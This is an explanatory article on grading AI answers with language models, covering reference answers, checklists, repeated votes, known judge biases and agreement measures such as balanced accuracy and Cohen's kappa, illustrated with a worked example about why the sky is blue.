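# Grading AI answers with language models: reference answers, checklists and repeated majority votes

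## What a grading model does

A grading model is a language model that assesses another model's output. Researchers call it a grader or a judge, and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Developers use graders to score models on benchmarks, to compare a new version with an old one, and to supply the reward signal in some kinds of training. The grader reads a task and a response and returns a verdict, which may be a number, a preference, or pass or fail. Evaluations differ in what else the grader is given and in the question it has to answer, and much of its reliability depends on those two choices.

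### Why free text needs a grader

A short program can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but this approach works badly on free text. Exact string matching accepts a response only if it repeats the reference answer, so it rejects "the FBI" when the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) counted such failures on 141 human-labeled answers to factual questions. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which only required the reference answer to appear somewhere in the response, rejected 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

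More sophisticated programs, which can for instance match "1/2" with "0.5", still tend to err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers on mathematics are almost never wrong when they accept an answer, but on average they recognize only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. On general science questions, that falls to between 35% and 58%. Most of these questions have short answers, but a checker has little to match in a paragraph of explanation, since two good paragraphs may share few phrases.

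People can grade a written paragraph, and evaluators generally treat expert judgment as the standard that automatic graders have to meet, but human grading is slow and expensive. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), human graders spent more than a minute per response on average, even with the correct answer in front of them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), language models made 13,760 judgments of medical answers and consultations, each covering eight candidates. At a minute per candidate, physicians would need over 1,800 hours to do the same work.

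So evaluators use a language model as a compromise. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes model-based graders as flexible on open-ended tasks. It also lists three weaknesses: they cost more than code, need calibration against people, and are non-deterministic, so the same grader can return different verdicts on the same response.

### A blue sky, graded four ways

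A small task will serve as an example. A user asks a model to explain to a child, in under 100 words, why the sky is blue. The physics is settled, and two American agencies publish it for schoolchildren, in NOAA's *Why Is the Sky Blue?* and NASA's *Why Is the Sky Blue?*. A reference answer (an answer known to be correct, which the grader can use for comparison) might go like this:

> Sunlight looks white, but it is all the colors of the rainbow mixed together. Light travels in waves. When sunlight reaches the air, tiny bits of gas scatter it in every direction. They scatter blue light much more than red light because blue light has shorter waves. So blue light reaches your eyes from all over the sky.

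A checklist for the same task breaks it into requirements, or checks, that the grader answers with yes or no:

1. Is the response under 100 words long?
2. Does it explain that the air scatters sunlight in all directions?
3. Does it give the right reason why blue light scatters more than red, namely that blue light has shorter waves?
4. Could a young child follow it, with no unexplained technical words?

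And here is the response to grade:

> Sunlight looks white, but it's really a whole rainbow mixed together! When sunlight reaches the air around our planet, it bumps into gazillions of tiny bits of gas, and they bounce it all over the place. Blue light has the longest waves of all the colors, so the air bounces it around much more than red. That's why, wherever you look in the sky on a sunny day, some of that bouncing blue light lands in your eyes!

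The answer is 88 words long, lively, and pitched about right for a child. But its explanation depends on the claim that blue light has longer waves than red light, when blue light's waves are actually shorter.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of grading with language models, described three forms of grading: scoring a single response, choosing between two responses, and grading with a reference solution. Grading with a checklist is a fourth. Many papers call a checklist a rubric, though some use that word for a description of what each score on a scale means. In the blue sky example, the grader has to answer a rather different question under each form.

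| Form | Question for the grader | Source of the right answer | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | How good is this response, from 1 to 10? | The grader | The grader |
| Choice between two | Which of these two responses is better? | The grader | The grader |
| Reference answer | Does this response agree with the reference? | The evaluator | Partly the evaluator |
| Checklist | Does this response meet check 1? Check 2? And so on | The evaluator, if the checks contain the facts | The evaluator |

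To give a sound score, the grader has to recall which color has the longer waves and detect that the response has it backwards. Then it has to determine how much the mistake should lower the score. The prompt gives no guidance on whether a charming explanation with a false reason in the middle deserves a 4 or an 8, and two sensible people might well disagree.

A grader that chooses between two responses doesn't need a scale, but it still has to know the physics and weigh accuracy against charm. Suppose the rival response is "The air scatters blue light more than red light because blue light has shorter waves. That blue light reaches you from the whole sky." It is correct and a little dull, so the grader has to decide how much the dullness matters. Zheng and colleagues also pointed out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Comparing every pair among ten models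 takes 45 match-ups per question. Scoring each response separately avoids this, but the scores can miss small differences and may shift when the evaluator changes the judge.

A grader that has the reference answer can compare "the longest waves" with "shorter waves than red light" and find the contradiction without knowing any optics. It still has to work out which differences matter. The response mentions gazillions and a game of catch, which the reference doesn't, but neither difference should count against the response.

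The four checks on the list return yes, yes, no and yes. A passing rule then turns these answers into a grade. If the rule requires a yes on every check, the response fails. If three are enough, the response passes even though its explanation is false. The first check hardly needs a language model, since a program can count words.

Evaluators can also combine the forms. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) used a prompt that contains both a reference answer and a description of each score from 1 to 5.

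### Judging and comparing

The forms in the table differ mainly in what the grader has to supply. In the first two rows, a single score and a choice between two answers, the grader judges quality directly, so it has to know the right answer and bring its own standard. In the last two, the evaluator supplies the right answer, the standard or both in advance, and the grader compares the response with what it was given.

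Chandak and colleagues define judging without an answer key as deciding whether a response belongs to the set of all correct answers to the question, which may amount to solving the problem. A grader with a reference answer only has to decide whether the response and the reference mean the same thing in the context of the question. That seems easier, and on the questions the researchers tested, providing a reference answer brought graders much closer to human verdicts.

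In direct judging, a model that can solve a problem can still misjudge answers to it. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary math problem that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could solve when given it separately. When it judged two other models' answers to the same problem, it gave the wrong verdict because those answers misled it.

Comparison isn't always easier, though. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for any graph (a network of points and lines) containing a loop. Checking for a loop directly is simple, but checking whether the response is the same graph as the reference, perhaps drawn differently, is a notoriously hard computing problem. A mismatch also wouldn't show that the response is wrong, since many graphs contain loops. A carelessly written checklist can lose its advantage too. If check 3 were "Is the explanation scientifically accurate?", the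 grader would again have to supply the physics from memory.

### Known biases of direct judging

Direct judges also respond to things unrelated to quality. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. When the researchers padded answers by restating a list in other words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9%. The researchers suspected that judges also favor their own answers, but had too little data to tell.

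Newer judges are less biased by the order and length of answers, but they still show both biases. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, the answer in first position had an advantage on every criterion and in every language. There is now also firm evidence that judges favor related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four older families of open models and found that each judge gave its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges gave that family. Ansari and colleagues had eight models rank one another's medical answers with the names hidden. All eight, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 (newer versions have since succeeded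 both), ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight.

### Random and systematic error

Those biases push verdicts in a consistent direction. Graders also waver for no visible reason, and the two problems call for different remedies.

Suppose an evaluator runs each of two graders ten independent times on check 3 for the same blue-sky response. The correct verdict is "no". Grader A answers "no" seven times. Grader B answers "yes" nine times, perhaps because the faulty sentence contains the expected ideas (blue light, waves, more bouncing) and has only one wrong word. A's three mistakes are random error, which varies between runs, so a majority vote can remove it. B's nine mistakes are systematic error, which recurs in most runs, so a majority vote keeps the wrong verdict and makes it look better supported than it is.

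Feng and colleagues separate systematic error from fluctuation slightly differently, for numerical scores. They treat the grader's average error over many runs as systematic and the rest as fluctuation, so averaging more runs reduces only the fluctuation. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, grader A averages 0.3 where the correct score is 0. By their definition, A has a systematic error of 0.3, which averaging more runs will not remove. A majority vote over many runs does correct it, because 0.3 is below one half. Pass-or-fail verdicts therefore depend on whether the grader errs in more or less than half of its runs on that response.

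Gupta and Joshi, who write about training, compare errors across responses instead of across rounds. They call an error systematic when it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. Exact string matching is the extreme case under either definition. It would reject the same 48 correct answers every time.

### Balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa

To count a grader's errors, an evaluator needs a set of responses with trusted labels, usually from people. In a hypothetical set of 100 explanations of why the sky is blue, experts would pass 80 and fail 20.

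| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should pass | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Should fail | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The grader is right on 86 of the 100 responses, an accuracy of 86%, but a grader that passed everything would reach 80%. This one makes four false fails (rejecting a response that should pass) and ten false passes (accepting one that should fail), so it accepts half of the bad responses.

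Balanced accuracy corrects for the uneven mix by averaging the accuracy on items that should pass and the accuracy on items that should fail. Here those are 76/80 (95%) and 10/20 (50%), so balanced accuracy is 72.5%. Guessing or passing everything would score 50%.

The choice of measure can change which grader an evaluator picks. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 violated a safety policy. Plain accuracy favored the second judge, by 90% to 85%, although it missed 36 of the violations and the first missed only 20. Balanced accuracy favored the first, by 81% to 75%. (The first judge did raise more false alarms, 133 against 69, so someone who minds false alarms more than missed violations could reasonably disagree with the ranking.)

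Collot and colleagues also show that a low accuracy shrinks the measured difference between models. On average, the measured difference in pass rates equals the true difference multiplied by the sum of the grader's two accuracies minus 1. For the blue-sky grader, this factor is 0.95 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.45, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 4.5 points on average. This assumes the grader errs at the same rates on both models, which is doubtful if one of them is related to the grader.

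Cohen's kappa measures something else, the agreement between two graders after subtracting what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the grader and the experts agree on 86% of responses. The experts pass 80% and the grader passes 86%, so if each gave verdicts at random at those rates, both would pass a response with probability 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.688 and both would fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.028. Chance agreement is therefore 0.716, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chandak and colleagues use Scott's pi, a similar measure on the same scale.

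A known weakness of kappa is that it changes with the proportion of responses that should fail. If the same grader, which passes 95% of the responses that should pass and fails 50% of those that should fail, grades 1,000 responses of which only 40 should fail, its accuracy rises to 93% and its kappa drops to 0.34, while its balanced accuracy stays at 72.5%. Collot and colleagues object to kappa for this reason, and because it measures consistency with another rater when the aim is to match the truth. The second objection has less force when the only available truth is another person's opinion. People also disagree with each other. The two annotators who checked facts for Feng and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.74, and the two who chose the better of two responses for Awuni and colleagues reached 0.48.

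## Grading against a reference answer

To grade a response against a reference answer, a program first checks whether the two match. If they do, the response passes. If they don't, a language model reads the question, the reference and the response, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference in substance.

### Match first, then ask the grader

The program runs first because it takes little compute and rarely accepts a wrong answer, so a match can settle the grade. But it rejects many correct answers, so responses that don't match go on to the grader.

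The hardest part of grading with a program is often finding the final answer in the response. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared a program with GPT-5 as graders on Korean college entrance exams in mathematics. GPT-5 received the correct answer and replied "Correct" or "Incorrect". On the 227 problems with whole-number answers, the program could grade by exact matching. It found a final answer in 70,431 of 95,072 runs (a run is one model's attempt at one problem), and on those it agreed with GPT-5 99.31% of the time.

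The program seems to have caused most of the 483 disagreements. When the response put its final answer in a box or contained only the answer, the program and the grader disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 runs. The other 463 came from the roughly 25,000 runs where the program had to extract a number from a likely phrase or the last line. Typically, it picked up an intermediate result from a long derivation, while the grader used the stated answer. It is therefore safer to let the program decide a grade only when the response clearly marks its answer, which evaluators can ask the tested model to do.

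But whole numbers are among the easiest answers to compare, and the check leaves out the quarter of runs in which the program found no answer.

### A working prompt

The prompt that Park and colleagues used is two sentences long and doesn't include the question. That is enough for numbers. For text, the question determines what counts as the same answer: "the 20th" agrees with "December 20" if the question asks on which day in December something happened, but not if it asks for the full date. A prompt for short factual answers might read:

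> You will see a question, a reference answer and a response. Decide whether the response gives the same answer as the reference. Treat the reference as correct, and do not solve the question yourself.
>
> Wording, units and notation may differ if the meaning is the same. Measured or calculated numbers match if they are within 1% of the reference. Dates and counts must match exactly. Ignore extra detail unless it contradicts the reference or the rest of the response.
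>
> Copy the response's final answer, then choose one label:
>
> - MATCH: the same answer, perhaps in more detail.
> - PARTIAL: consistent with the reference, but less specific, or only some of the items the question asks for.
> - DIFFERENT: another answer.
> - NO ANSWER: a refusal, a reply that does not address the question, or several answers with no choice between them.
>
> If you believe the reference is wrong, still grade against it, and add the word CHECK.

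Suppose the question is how far the Moon is from the Earth on average, and the reference is 384,400 km.

| Response | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 239,000 miles | MATCH | This is about 384,600 km, well within 1% |
| 384,400 km, or about 30 Earths side by side | MATCH | The extra detail contradicts nothing |
| Roughly 400,000 km | DIFFERENT | It is 4% too high |
| Hundreds of thousands of kilometers | PARTIAL | True, but less specific |
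| Either 384,400 km or 150 million km | NO ANSWER | It doesn't commit to one answer |

The 1% limit comes from Chandak and colleagues, who gave it to their human graders. It needs the exception for dates because 1% of 1969 is almost 20 years. For a casual question, an evaluator might reasonably set a looser limit and accept 400,000 km.

Researchers disagree about partial answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) told its human annotators to mark "December" as incorrect when the reference is "December 20", and to accept "December 20, in Paris" if the addition is correct. Feng and colleagues are more lenient. If they have no other evidence about an answer, they give it 0.85 points out of 1 when it is only less specific and 0.6 when it covers only some of the requested items. With a separate PARTIAL label, an evaluator can change how much credit partial answers get without rerunning the grader.

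However, in-between labels like that one were among the least repeatable when Feng and colleagues ran four early graders twice on the same answers. The label "cannot judge" was also among the least repeatable, and between 79% and 89% of the answers that received it were correct. The prompt above therefore doesn't offer "cannot judge".

NO ANSWER should be a separate label because a refusal and a wrong answer are different failures, even if both score zero. The label also closes a loophole that Chandak and colleagues warn about: a model could give vague or multiple answers, one of which might be marked correct. They did not test how reliably graders reject such answers.

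### Questions the grader can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a model can grade answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts judged each of the 1,200 responses three times, marking a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

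Five of the six models then served as graders, and each grade was decided by majority vote over five rounds. The experts had also judged these models' own answers, so the researchers knew which questions each grader could answer. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each grader and the experts when the grader assessed one response at a time.

| Grader | Questions it got right: no reference | Questions it got right: expert reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Questions it got wrong: expert reference |
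|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every grader did worse on the questions it couldn't answer, and most fell close to chance. With the expert reference, agreement on the same responses was between 0.56 and 0.81 (last column). This suggests that the graders did worse because they lacked the answer, not because the responses were hard for anyone to grade.

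All five models date from 2024, and their successors can answer far more of these questions. But the problem remains, because evaluators measuring the best models look for questions that those models still get wrong.

A small model with a reference can also grade better than a large model without one. Qwen 2.5 7B, by far the smallest of the five, scored 0.54 and 0.56 with the expert reference, while GPT-4o scored 0.46 and 0.16 without it. The two models got different questions wrong, so these figures don't cover quite the same responses, but Krumdick and colleagues report that the small model with a reference can also beat the large one without a reference when both grade the same set.

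A reference that the grader writes itself can make its grading worse. In a second test, each grader had to pick the correct response from a pair. On the questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own and 0.83 with the expert's. If the grader's own answer is wrong, it judges the responses against that mistake. Graders that used their own references also favored their own responses more.

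Experts can reasonably check a model's drafts instead of writing every reference from scratch, although this may give some advantage to the model that wrote the drafts. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that people had confirmed GPT-4o answered correctly. Across the five graders, kappa was 0.69 with expert-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's confirmed answers and 0.46 with no reference. The margins of error on the first two figures overlap.

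### Without a reference, graders pass too much

Graders without a reference answer err mostly by accepting wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues examined the mistakes of two strong models of the time, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and found that more than 80% were false passes. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found the same tendency in three languages. In some settings, adding the reference to the prompt changed as many as 85% of the verdicts, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments.

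Judge models also give generous numerical ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 of them and found that their scores bunched near the top of the scale. The paper's explanation is that most responses look strong when judged one at a time. The wrong blue-sky answer, for example, looks strong on its own because it is fluent, friendly and mostly right.

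Some evaluators have to work without references because nobody has written any. Kranti and Vajjala recommend that they first collect references for a sample and grade it with and without them. If many verdicts change, the grader isn't reliable enough to use without references.

### Agreement with human graders

Chandak and colleagues tested how closely a grader agrees with a person when both have the same reference answer. They started from two multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond (198 hard science questions) and MMLU-Pro (12,000 questions from many subjects). They removed the answer options, had four models answer in free text, and used the correct option as the reference. Two of the researchers independently graded about 800 responses for each test, using web search and calculators.

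Without the answer options, many of the questions were too vague or had several right answers. The researchers kept only those that both graders considered specific and thought had only one right answer, which left 126 from GPQA-Diamond and 493 of the 800 they had sampled from MMLU-Pro. Law, psychology and history lost the most questions.

They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa but uses the average of the two pass rates to calculate chance agreement. In the earlier example of 100 blue-sky explanations, the experts pass 80% and the grader 86%, averaging 83%. Chance agreement is 0.83² + 0.17² = 0.718. Observed agreement is 0.86, so pi is (0.86 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or about 0.50, close to the kappa of 0.51.

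On both tests, small Qwen3 models came close to the agreement between the two people. Larger DeepSeek and Llama models fell within the range of human disagreement.

The researchers ran a similar comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems where a program can determine the correct verdict. Given the reference answer, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size) reached a pi of 0.97. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 with the reference answer and only 0.72 without it. Chandak and colleagues note that models from two years earlier were poor at this kind of grading.

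A pi of 0.97 is far above the kappas in *No Free Labels*, which were at most 0.81 for grading one response at a time, even with an expert reference. The two studies differ more in their tasks than in their models. Chandak and colleagues asked whether a short answer matched, while Krumdick and colleagues asked whether every part of a long response was right. Krumdick's experts gave the same definite verdict in all three judgments on only 54% of responses. Evaluators who grade long answers shouldn't expect the agreement rates that studies report for short ones.

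Generating and grading free-text answers cost no more in total than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they saw the options, often working through each one. Model rankings stayed much the same across the three graders the researchers used.

### When the reference is wrong

All these results depend on a correct reference, but published references often contain mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. They rewrote all 15 before running their experiments.

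To measure the harm such mistakes do, they also gave graders references that people had deliberately made wrong while keeping the style. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the experts was 0.21 with these references, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with references taken at random from other questions. The graders could apparently ignore an irrelevant reference, but a plausible one with a mistake in it led them to reject correct responses that didn't match it. Sometimes, though, a grader detected the mistake and overruled the reference.

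A grader may overrule a reference answer that it should follow. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 graders by replacing correct references with wrong ones and writing responses to match each version. A grader that follows its instructions should pass whichever response matches the reference it is given. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o did this with 98.5% accuracy when the reference was correct, but only 49.8% when it was wrong. Rejecting every response would have scored 50%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Both are now older models.

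The graders' own knowledge seems to have interfered, since accuracy hardly changed when the replacement agreed with it. Larger models weren't reliably better, and neither detailed instructions nor worked examples solved the problem. However, one Qwen3 model's accuracy fell to 49.3% in its ordinary version but only to 85.2% in the version that reasons at length before answering.

The risk is greatest when the reference is right and the grader is out of date. If a record was broken after the grader's training ended, the grader may reject a response that names the new holder, even if the reference gives the same name. Evaluators can test for this by swapping a few references.

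The CHECK line in the prompt above is a precaution against both problems. It lets the grader flag a doubtful reference without changing its verdict, although Lee and colleagues' results suggest that weaker graders may change the verdict anyway. The evaluator also gets a short list of flagged references to review.

### When there is more than one right answer

A reference can be correct and still leave out other correct answers. Feng and colleagues estimated how often this happens in EVOUNA, a public collection of answers to trivia and search questions whose labels depend on agreement with reference lists. About 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct. Only about 4% of the answers marked correct were factually wrong. Repeated grading is unlikely to help, since the reference lacks the same answers in every round.

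The simplest remedy is to list more reference answers. That works for a question with three acceptable answers, but not for one with thousands, such as a request to summarize an article. For such requests, a single reference can make the judge less accurate, as Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found with news summaries in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. Their judge had to identify the sentences that misrepresented the article. Given the article, it had a balanced accuracy of 77%. When the researchers added a good human-written summary as a reference, this fell to 62%, because the judge now flagged 70% of the accurate sentences instead of 31%. The researchers think the judge treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported, even when the article supported it.

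The same researchers found the opposite on questions with a single correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 65% when the grader was given only the question and the answer, 85% when background material was added, and 92% when the reference answer replaced the background material. The summary result comes from one judge and one dataset, but it makes sense because a grader needs the source material or a list of requirements more than one good example when many different outputs would be acceptable.

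For factual questions, Feng and colleagues propose a grader called FactForm, which trusts the references when they match and looks elsewhere when they don't. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes search queries from the question alone, and a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia. The response plays no part in this, so it can't influence the evidence.
2. A second call to the model condenses the passages into a short factual note, or reports that they don't settle the question.
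3. The grader receives the question, the references, the note and the response, and fills in a fixed form. The form covers whether the response commits to an answer, how that answer relates to the references, whether the note supports it, what the grader itself knows, and whether the response makes a false statement about the very thing asked.
4. A program turns the form into a score between 0 and 1.

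| What the form shows | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidate answers | 0.25 |
| Agrees with a reference | 1 |
| Doesn't match a reference, but the note supports it | 1 |
| Doesn't match a reference, and the note contradicts it | 0 |
| Less specific than the reference, note silent | 0.85 |
| Only some of the requested items, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different answer, note silent, grader believes it correct / is unsure / believes it incorrect | 0.75 / 0.5 / 0 |

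A false statement about the thing asked multiplies the score by 0.25. The result counts for 90% of the final score, and the other 10% is the grader's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the response. For instance, if the grader estimates that probability at 0.9, an answer that is missing from the references but supported by the note scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

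The researchers tested FactForm on 998 new EVOUNA answers, 400 of which people had checked for factual correctness. It deducted an average of 0.082 points from correct answers, compared with 0.198 for an ordinary pass-or-fail grader using the same references. It was more lenient with wrong answers, giving them an average of 0.073 points, compared with 0.027. When correct and wrong answers count equally, FactForm's average error was 0.077 and the ordinary grader's was 0.112. Both the form and the retrieved facts contributed to the improvement. Giving the note to ordinary graders also reduced their error, but not to FactForm's level.

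If the references are complete and up to date, comparing answers against them is simpler and probably more accurate than using FactForm. Among answers that are correct according to EVOUNA's references, the ordinary grader had a lower error than FactForm. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer, and a mistake in its note can lead it to accept a wrong answer. The evidence so far covers only short factual answers in English.

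### When the conclusion matches but the reasoning doesn't

A grader using the prompt above looks for the response's final answer, which is the wrong thing to compare in an explanation. The faulty blue-sky response and the reference both conclude that air scatters blue light much more than red, so a grader that compares only conclusions will find a match and miss the false claim about wavelengths.

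Researchers sometimes choose to grade only the final answer. Park and colleagues, for example, asked their grader only whether the final answer was correct, as in a short-answer exam. But a model can then earn full marks for a lucky guess or for two errors that cancel out.

How much the reasoning should count depends on the task, and the grader can't infer that from the reference answer alone. Thai bar examiners follow an official scale, reproduced in *NitiBench+* (2026), that awards at most 1 point out of 10 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning. Examiners can disagree widely even with such a scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points to an essay that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive provision, while three model graders all gave between 5.5 and 6.

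For an explanation, the prompt should state which parts of the reference are essential. In the blue-sky task, the evaluator could replace the instruction about the final answer with this one: "The response must give the same reason as the reference for why blue light scatters more. Its examples, tone and level of detail may differ." If an answer has many essential parts, it is easier to split the reference into separate requirements and have the grader check each one.

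## Grading against a checklist, one requirement at a time

A checklist replaces one broad comparison with several narrow ones, so anyone who disputes a grade can see which requirement decided it. How well this works depends largely on the wording of the checks and how many the grader has to decide at once.

### From a task to a list of checks

The blue-sky checklist takes the word limit and the young reader from the task, and the scattering and the shorter waves from the reference answer. To decide which facts in a reference to require, the evaluator can ask whether a good response could leave each one out. For example, the blue-sky reference includes the fact that sunlight is a mixture of all the colors. The short, dull rival answer is correct but never mentions this, so a check that required it would wrongly fail that answer.

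Evaluators often have a model write the first draft of the checklist. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reproduces a prompt for this, which calls for two to eight yes-or-no questions in most cases, phrased so that "yes" always means success. The questions should cover everything clearly relevant to the instruction and reuse its wording where possible.

That prompt gives the model only the instruction, so the model has to supply any facts itself. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit that implements ten published configurations, lists the use of a reference response as one of the main differences between methods. The reference matters a great deal at this stage on factual tasks. If the model wrote into check 3 that blue light has longer waves, the mistake would affect every grade based on that check.

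### Checks that a grader can decide

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests how well models decide single checks. They took the checks from existing benchmarks, where people had written or validated them, and first removed the ones that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, about 6% of the total.

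Their standard was that a grader should be able to reach the same yes or no each time from the task and the response alone. This rules out checks that ask for a personal preference, depend on missing outside information, or combine several independent conditions. In one of their examples, a requirement to use the most up-to-date information can be checked only if the task specifies a source or a date.

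Check 4 on the blue-sky list doesn't meet this standard. The table shows a better version and a second bad check that an evaluator might be tempted to add.

| Bad check | Problem | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| Could a young child follow it, with no unexplained technical words? | It has two conditions, and the first is a matter of opinion | Does the response either avoid technical words or explain each one? "Wavelength," "molecule" and "spectrum" count as technical. |
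| Is the explanation up to date and free of common misconceptions? | It has two conditions, no date or source, and no list of misconceptions | Does the response avoid claiming that the sky gets its color from the ocean? |

The rewritten checks cover only part of what the evaluator cares about. A response can avoid jargon and still confuse a child with a 60-word sentence. The evaluator could add a limit on sentence length, which a program can measure, but no set of such checks will capture everything that makes an explanation easy to follow.

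Splitting can also go too far, because conditions that only make sense together belong in one check. Check 3 requires a fact (blue light has shorter waves) and its role as the reason blue light scatters more. If the evaluator split these into two checks, a response could pass both by mentioning the short waves and saying that blue light scatters more because it is "lighter".

A checklist item can look sensible and still make grading worse. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve grading, and that the unhelpful items often overlapped with ones people had written. Evaluators therefore need to test a checklist on real responses before relying on it.

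### The case for checklists

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, first posted in 2024, final version published in 2025) compared checklists with scores on a scale. To build a checklist, people split a quality such as fluency into parts such as grammar and readability, and write a yes-or-no question for each part. GPT-4o then adds variations and more detailed questions, and removes questions that are redundant or stray from the quality's definition. For news summaries, 15 human-written questions grew into a list of 113. The score for each quality is the share of its questions that the grader answers yes.

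The researchers had 12 models grade 1,600 news summaries and a set of chatbot replies, all of which people had already scored for four qualities. They also ran the same models with G-Eval, an earlier method that asks the model to rate each quality on a scale. Newer models have since replaced all 12.

The table below gives averages over the 12 models. Correlation means Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the grader and people rank the responses and equals 1 if the rankings are identical. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two graders, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure.

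| | Summaries: scale | Summaries: checklist | Replies: scale | Replies: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Agreement between graders (alpha) | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Agreement between graders (kappa) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The checklist mainly made the choice of grader matter less, because correlation with human grades rose most for models that had done badly with a scale. On summaries, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while that of Mistral Large, the best of the 12 models, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55.

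The size of the gain in agreement is less clear. The paper's abstract gives an average of 0.45, which is larger than any difference in the table. Some of the gain comes from having only two possible answers. When the researchers converted the scale scores into high and low, kappa rose to 0.28 on summaries and as much as 0.39 on replies. The checklist's kappa was still much higher on summaries, at 0.48, but only slightly higher on replies, at 0.45.

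The smallest models still often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.24 on summaries and 0.17 on replies. The large open models reached a kappa of 0.67 on both.

Lengthening the checklists with questions from GPT-4o helped little. Without those questions, the average correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.46 on summaries and from 0.55 to 0.53 on replies, so an evaluator with a dozen well-chosen questions probably doesn't need more.

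Checklists also measure something slightly different from an overall impression, even when people do the grading. Three people applied the checklist to 20 summaries, and their results correlated at 0.69 with the scores that other people had originally given on a scale. Lee, Kim and colleagues describe two situations where the difference could matter. Very poor responses may get "no" on almost every question, which makes it hard to tell which are worse. A yes-or-no answer may also not be fair to a long text that starts well and ends badly.

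### When one whole rubric did better

The conclusion of *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict *CheckEval*. This report from the research organization RAND compares five grading methods on four tasks with expert scores: school essays, answers to biology questions, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests.

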